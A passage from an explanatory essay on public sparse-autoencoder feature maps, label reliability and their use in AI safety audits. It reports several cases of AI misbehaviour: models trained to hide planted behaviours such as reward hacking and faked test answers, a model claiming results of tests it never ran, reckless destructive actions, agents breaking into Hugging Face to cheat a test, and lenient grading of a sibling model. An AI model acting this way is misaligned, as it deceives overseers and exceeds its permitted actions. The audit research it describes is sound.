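|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

People led only on simulation. But a language model did all the scoring, so the table can't show advantages that such a model fails to detect.

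People also write vague labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features. A shared label may be true of each feature, but readers can't use it to tell those features apart.

The evidence on whether models can replace people as judges is mixed. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's predictions of where features would be active, and their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time. The scores based on those answers had a correlation of 0.74, which is good, but people and the model could still rate individual features differently. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 gave correlations above 0.81, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

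Agreement was much lower on a harder question. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and three psychologists judged 723 candidate features for abstract concepts. The model accepted 286, while the psychologists, after discussing their disagreements, accepted 138. Only 103 were on both lists. If the psychologists had reviewed only the model's choices, they would have had 60% fewer features to review but missed a quarter of the ones they considered valid.

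Labels can also miss what makes a feature useful. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) checked Neuronpedia's labels for 140 features that helped predict summary quality. Of these, 27 had no label, and another 50 had labels on apparently unrelated topics. Some of these features may have been useful only by coincidence. Even so, a search of the labels for words about quality would have found very few of the 140.

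### In defence of rough labels

SAEs and their labels can still be useful despite these problems. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of SAEs. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), a program that read only Neuronpedia's labels sorted features into three categories (agency, event and world) better than chance. The study defined the categories from the features' activity, and the labels were older than the study, so nobody had written them to fit the categories.

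Better training can also reduce some of the faults. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the older penalty on total feature strength were more stable across seeds than the newer kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active. *C²R* presents a training method that reduces absorption. Researchers can compare such methods with *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests whose results are public on Neuronpedia. It measures absorption directly and tests whether features can identify a concept or help remove knowledge from a model. A lucky label is less likely to pass these tests, but a poor SAE can still do well on some of them. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs came close to normal ones on two, scoring 0.69 versus 0.72 at identifying concepts and 0.73 versus 0.72 at changing specific facts in the model's answers.

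A rough label is enough for many purposes. A researcher who wants ideas about where to look can search a map, read the example texts and discard the bad matches, so a wrong label wastes only a few minutes. A wrong label does more harm if an auditor reports that a feature labeled "deception" stayed inactive and concludes that the model did not deceive anyone.

Researchers who need better labels can write new ones for the few features that matter. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends using the researcher's own texts for this, since public labels come from other data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also gives the labelling model ten documents that do not activate the feature, which can rule out labels that are too broad. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026)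 have an AI agent propose several competing labels and write prompts to test them. The agent's labels were better than those written in one attempt, and it leaves a record of its tests that others can check.

Another option is to restrict the wording of labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language for describing patterns. Its labels were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent, and they helped people understand what features respond to. Like Gene Ontology's fixed terms, they would also make it easier for software to detect when two labels conflict.

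### Descriptions without a fixed list of features

Newer tools avoid some of these problems by not using a stock of labelled features at all. A natural language autoencoder, the tool Anthropic tried in its audit test, consists of two modified copies of the studied model. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the error

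‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The text can combine ideas freely, so it doesn't depend on whether an SAE happened to find a feature for each one.

However, training rewards descriptions that identify the activation, whether or not they are true. If the two copies come to use "a French chef" as a sign for some pattern in the activation, the phrase can improve the reconstruction even when the studied text mentions no chef. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate at which such tools make false claims about the text does not fall with training. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the describing copy first learns from explanations written by another language model, so it may pick up that model's habits.

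Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and improved the results with changes that included using activations from several layers and positions. They found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but long training could make some of the auditing results worse. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an auditing tool is better.

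The Jacobian lens describes an activation by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. It starts with a table of numbers, J, that records how small changes at one layer affect the model's last layer, averaged over many texts. Each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary also has its own output direction u. The lens gives it the score

score = u · (J h)

and lists the words with the highest scores. No labelling model is involved, so nothing in the list is invented. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the researchers used the lens in the same way to describe a direction inside a model. A map could use it to describe the likely effect of every feature.

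*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the lens works with single tokens, and that in the last layers it mostly repeats what the model is about to output. "Secret" might appear on the list, but no single word means "hiding a motive from the user". Because J is an average over many texts, the lens can also be wrong about the particular text an auditor is studying.

### What more votes could fix

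More human votes could correct some of these errors, but most need different evidence or a different map:

| Problem | Would more votes on the same examples help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller was careless or chose a vague phrase | Yes | A structured vocabulary |
| The label fits only the strongest examples | No, because every voter sees the same examples | Weaker examples, and similar texts that leave the feature inactive |
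| The label omits the feature's effect, or a language it misses | No | Interventions, and texts in other languages |
| The feature is silent on some cases of its concept | No | A better SAE, or a direct test for the concept |
| The SAE found no feature for the concept | No | More training runs, or a different tool |

A low score doesn't show which of these problems a feature has. *Interpreto* (2025) warns that a concept may be hard to interpret because of a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation, and that researchers have no reliable way to tell which. *DECODE* (2026) partly addresses this with a visual tool that compares several labels and several scores for each feature. The feature itself is more likely to be the problem if all its labels score badly than if only one does. Three experts tried the tool on 16,384 features. The tool still relies on language models to write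 and judge the labels, so the results could agree only because the models make the same mistake.

Better labels can reveal absorption but not fix it. Volunteers could change "starts with S" to "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words". The new label would be more accurate and would alert auditors to the exceptions, but the feature would still not activate on "short".

People may therefore be more useful for supplying test texts than for voting on labels. Karne had a language model write the reworded sentences and asked two native speakers of each language to check them. The speakers accepted 96% of the English sentences without changes, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections were a few words long, but a reviewer who didn't know Serbian could not have made them.

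## What a safety audit could take from a public map

Audits have so far used feature labels mainly to decide where to look. The best evidence on how much the labels help comes from models with a planted secret, because in a real audit nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams try to discover it. The objective was reward hacking (earning high marks in training by methods the trainers did not intend). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. But four teams are too few to compare many tools, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

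### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They made 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and to avoid admitting it. For example, some copies subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others invent citations about AI safety. The auditor investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

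One of the tools resembled a public map. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, had published an SAE for the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers put 50 general questions to a copy and recorded the 50 most active features at each token. They had a language model discard the tokens whose features had no common theme, and gave the auditor the rest.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The SAE features helped little on any type of copy. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, another model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited copy continued them.

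Features did help with one copy, which was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The auditor identified this scepticism in one of 16 attempts without the features and in eight of 16 with them. Features related to AI governance and criticism of governments led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

This example is weaker evidence than it looks. If the features had made no difference, an improvement this large would still occur by chance in about one comparison in 130, and the researchers could choose their example from 56 copies. The copy in this example was also one of twelve they had used to develop their tools.

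Another copy had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the program. The SAE picked out features for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A map can therefore label a relevant feature correctly and still not help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable auditors may make better use of such clues.

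Real audits could be harder than these tests because, as the researchers warn, narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces inside a model than a behaviour that emerges gradually. They could also be easier, because Goodfire trained its SAE on the model before anyone planted the behaviours, so the SAE may have lacked features for whatever the extra training added.

### Features in Anthropic's system cards

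AI developers can examine the internals of their own models, and Anthropic reports some of the results in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April and included work on features connected with transgressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An auditor would search for labels like these, but outsiders can't test them without access to the model.

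In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This internal evidence helped Anthropic interpret behaviour it could already see.

By September the method had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation that used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into sentences. Its section on model internals mentions no labelled features. A Claude model read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged and looked for places where these sentences differed from what the audited model had said. The Claude model then sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them.

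In one transcript, the model wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and said one "wins decisively" in its test runs. The autoencoder produced sentences stating that the model had never run the test. Anyone could confirm this, because the model had no tools for running code in that conversation.

A second finding is harder to check. During a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the tool's sentences described the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief mention that the scenario might be a roleplay or a test, which fits the finding but doesn't confirm it. Since this kind of tool sometimes invents details, an auditor should put more weight on the first example.

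Anthropic's September investigation started from suspicious transcripts, so it did not depend on anyone having labelled the right feature correctly. Anthropic may still use labelled features elsewhere.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outsiders have recently gained some access to closed models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would examine its systems from within:

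| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed |
| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

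Goodfire's assignment is the closest to using a map of model internals. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work but welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

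Goodfire's recent research also suggests that an auditor may not need a general map. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes, which are detectors trained on a model's activations to recognize one chosen behaviour, and reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. A probe needs examples of the behaviour, so it suits a problem the auditor can already describe, while a map might help with problems nobody has thought to look for.

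The other assessors have short assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how removals affect its conclusions.

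Critics say the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

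### The strongest models have no public map

Neuronpedia covers only models with downloadable weights, which leaves out the strongest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also limits direct use of Claude Mythos 5.1 to people and organizations it has vetted. Outsiders with ordinary access to a closed model can read its answers, but they can't record its activations, train an SAE on them or amplify a feature.

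If a developer published a map of a closed model, outsiders could not test the labels on the model itself. They could check whether a label sounded reasonable for the example texts, but they would have to trust the developer about which texts it had left out and whether the listed activity was correct.

A map of the released model might also come too late. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to cheat on a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind this incident. That problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor investigating something similar would need maps of the model at several stages of training.

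Fully open models, which are published with their training data and methods, allow much deeper investigation. The research institute Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in one of its fully open models to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes. If a feature label suggests that a model represents something undesirable, training examples can help explain how it got there.

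Auditors of closed models can still use public maps to prepare. They could plant a behaviour in an open model, search that model's map for signs of it, and measure how often the labels lead them to the right features. The labels would not transfer to a closed model, because each SAE has its own features. The success rate might not transfer either, especially if the closed model is much more capable.

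### Finding twenty features among 16,384

Even with a complete public map, searching by label for something rare is difficult. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a map has 16,384 features, 20 of which are relevant to deception. An auditor searches the labels and finds 70% of the relevant features. The search also wrongly flags 2% of the others:

relevant features found = 0.70 × 20 = 14

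false alarms = 0.02 × 16,364 ≈ 327

The auditor now has 341 features to examine, and only about 4% of them are relevant. As in Space Warps, the target is so rare that false alarms outnumber real finds. The auditor can identify the false alarms by testing the features, though this takes time. The six relevant features that the search missed are a bigger problem, because nothing on the list would lead the auditor to them.

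A second set of labels might help. The chance that both sets miss a relevant feature is

0.30 × q

where q is the chance that the second set misses a feature the first has already missed. If the two labellers make mistakes independently, q is also 0.30 and the share of missed features falls from 30% to 9%. If they make identical mistakes, q is 1 and the share stays at 30%. The auditor also has to choose whether to examine features flagged by either set or only those flagged by both:

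| Labels used | Relevant features found, on average | False alarms | Share of flagged features that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 14 | 327 | 4% |
| Two independent sets, flagged by either | 18.2 | 648 | 3% |
| Two independent sets, flagged by both | 9.8 | 7 | 60% |
| Two sets with identical errors, either rule | 14 | 327 | 4% |

An auditor looking for danger would normally choose "either", because missing a relevant feature is worse than examining an irrelevant one. Choosing "both" gives a list with far fewer irrelevant features, but misses more than half of the relevant ones.

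Real labellers probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. If q is 0.6, for example, the two sets together would miss 18% of relevant features. Agreement between the sets can't reveal q, so the auditor has to measure it on features whose meaning is already well established, or lower it by giving the labellers different evidence. One could read the texts that activate a feature while the other studies how the feature changes the model's output.

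### What 300 correct labels can prove

A map's maintainers might instead check a random sample of labels. The labels in the first example would probably fail, since about six in a sample of 300 would wrongly suggest deception. Suppose a better map passes, with 300 correct labels out of 300. If e is the share of wrong labels in the whole map, the chance of this result is

(1 − e)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when e is about 1%, so the maintainers can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong, which would be an excellent result for a general-purpose map.

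A perfect score on a random check of 300 of the map's 16,384 labels is weak evidence that the 20 features relevant to deception are labelled correctly. It supports, with 95% confidence, an overall error rate of at most about 1%, but 1% is about 164 labels, which could include all 20. There is also a 69% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. The maintainers would have the same chance of a perfect score if all 20 labels were wrong and every other label were correct.

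An auditor would learn more from a sample of features likely to matter. They could write pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether one person deceives another, and list the features that are active mainly on the texts with deception. They could then check how many of those features a search by label would have found.

This check needs many relevant features to be precise. If the auditor sampled 20 from a larger group and the search found them all, the search could still miss as much as 14% of that group, by the same calculation. But this figure is about deception specifically, and the check of 300 random labels could not provide one.

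### Contributors with an interest in the result

These calculations treat mistakes as accidental, but some contributors may care what an audit finds. A developer would like its model to look safe, a competitor might want it to look unsafe, and a researcher may want the map to support an earlier finding. Even honest contributors can bias the map, because people tend to examine an unwelcome result more closely than a welcome one.

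A low average error rate does little to rule out this kind of bias. The 20 relevant features in the example make up about 0.12% of the map, so all of their labels could be misleading while the average error rate stayed very low.

Commercial ties also make interests hard to separate. Goodfire published the SAE used in *AuditBench* and now works at OpenAI as an assessor. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company, which Anthropic also backs. These ties don't show that Goodfire's work is biased, but a reader would want to know about them. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a public map could at least require the disclosures.

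Models that write labels could favour a developer too. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, the model was slightly more lenient if told that another Claude had produced them. The difference was about 0.1 points out of 10, and the test was of grading, not labelling. The result is still a reason to get labels for sensitive features from more than one developer's models.

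Three safeguards would help, and the older projects have used versions of all of them. One is provenance, which lets an auditor exclude every label from a contributor with a known interest and see whether the conclusion changes. For this to work, the map has to record who paid for each label, which model wrote it and which account uploaded it, and contributors have to identify themselves honestly.

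Frozen versions of a map let others check what the auditor saw. FlyWire publishes numbered releases for this reason. If an audit report cites a particular release, later edits to the map's labels can't change the report's evidence. A release also preserves mistakes, so the map needs a public list of later corrections.

The organizers of a map could keep some texts secret and measure how well each label predicts a feature's activity on them, much as CASP tests programs on unpublished protein structures. This would make it harder to write labels that score well without being right. Someone would have to guard the texts and replace them once they became public. Contributors would also need to trust whoever chooses the texts, because a test with no examples of deception could give a misleading "deception" label a good score.

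### Testing features afresh

Auditors could avoid many of these problems by treating public labels only as leads and testing every important feature themselves. They would check which new texts activate the feature and what changes when they amplify or suppress it. The result would depend much less on who wrote the original label or why.

The auditor in *AuditBench* used features this way in its successful attempts. It asked about AI regulation because of the labels, but its evidence came from the model's answers. This approach is also practical for a short list. At an hour per feature, one person could test the 341 flagged features in the invented example in about two months, compared with about eight years for the whole map.

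But poor leads can harm an audit even if the auditor tests them. In one version of *AuditBench*, the auditor could read summaries of conversations from another automated audit. When it did, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and often pursued ideas from the summaries instead of its own. Its overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with ordinary chat alone. An auditor with a long list of features labelled "deception" might similarly neglect problems that aren't on the list.

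Testing the leads also can't recover a feature that the search missed, so auditors need to search by activity as well as by label.

An audit report should also describe the auditor's own test instead of relying on a feature's public label. For example, a finding that suppressing the feature changed the model's answer in 30 of 50 test conversations would be useful evidence even if the label were wrong.
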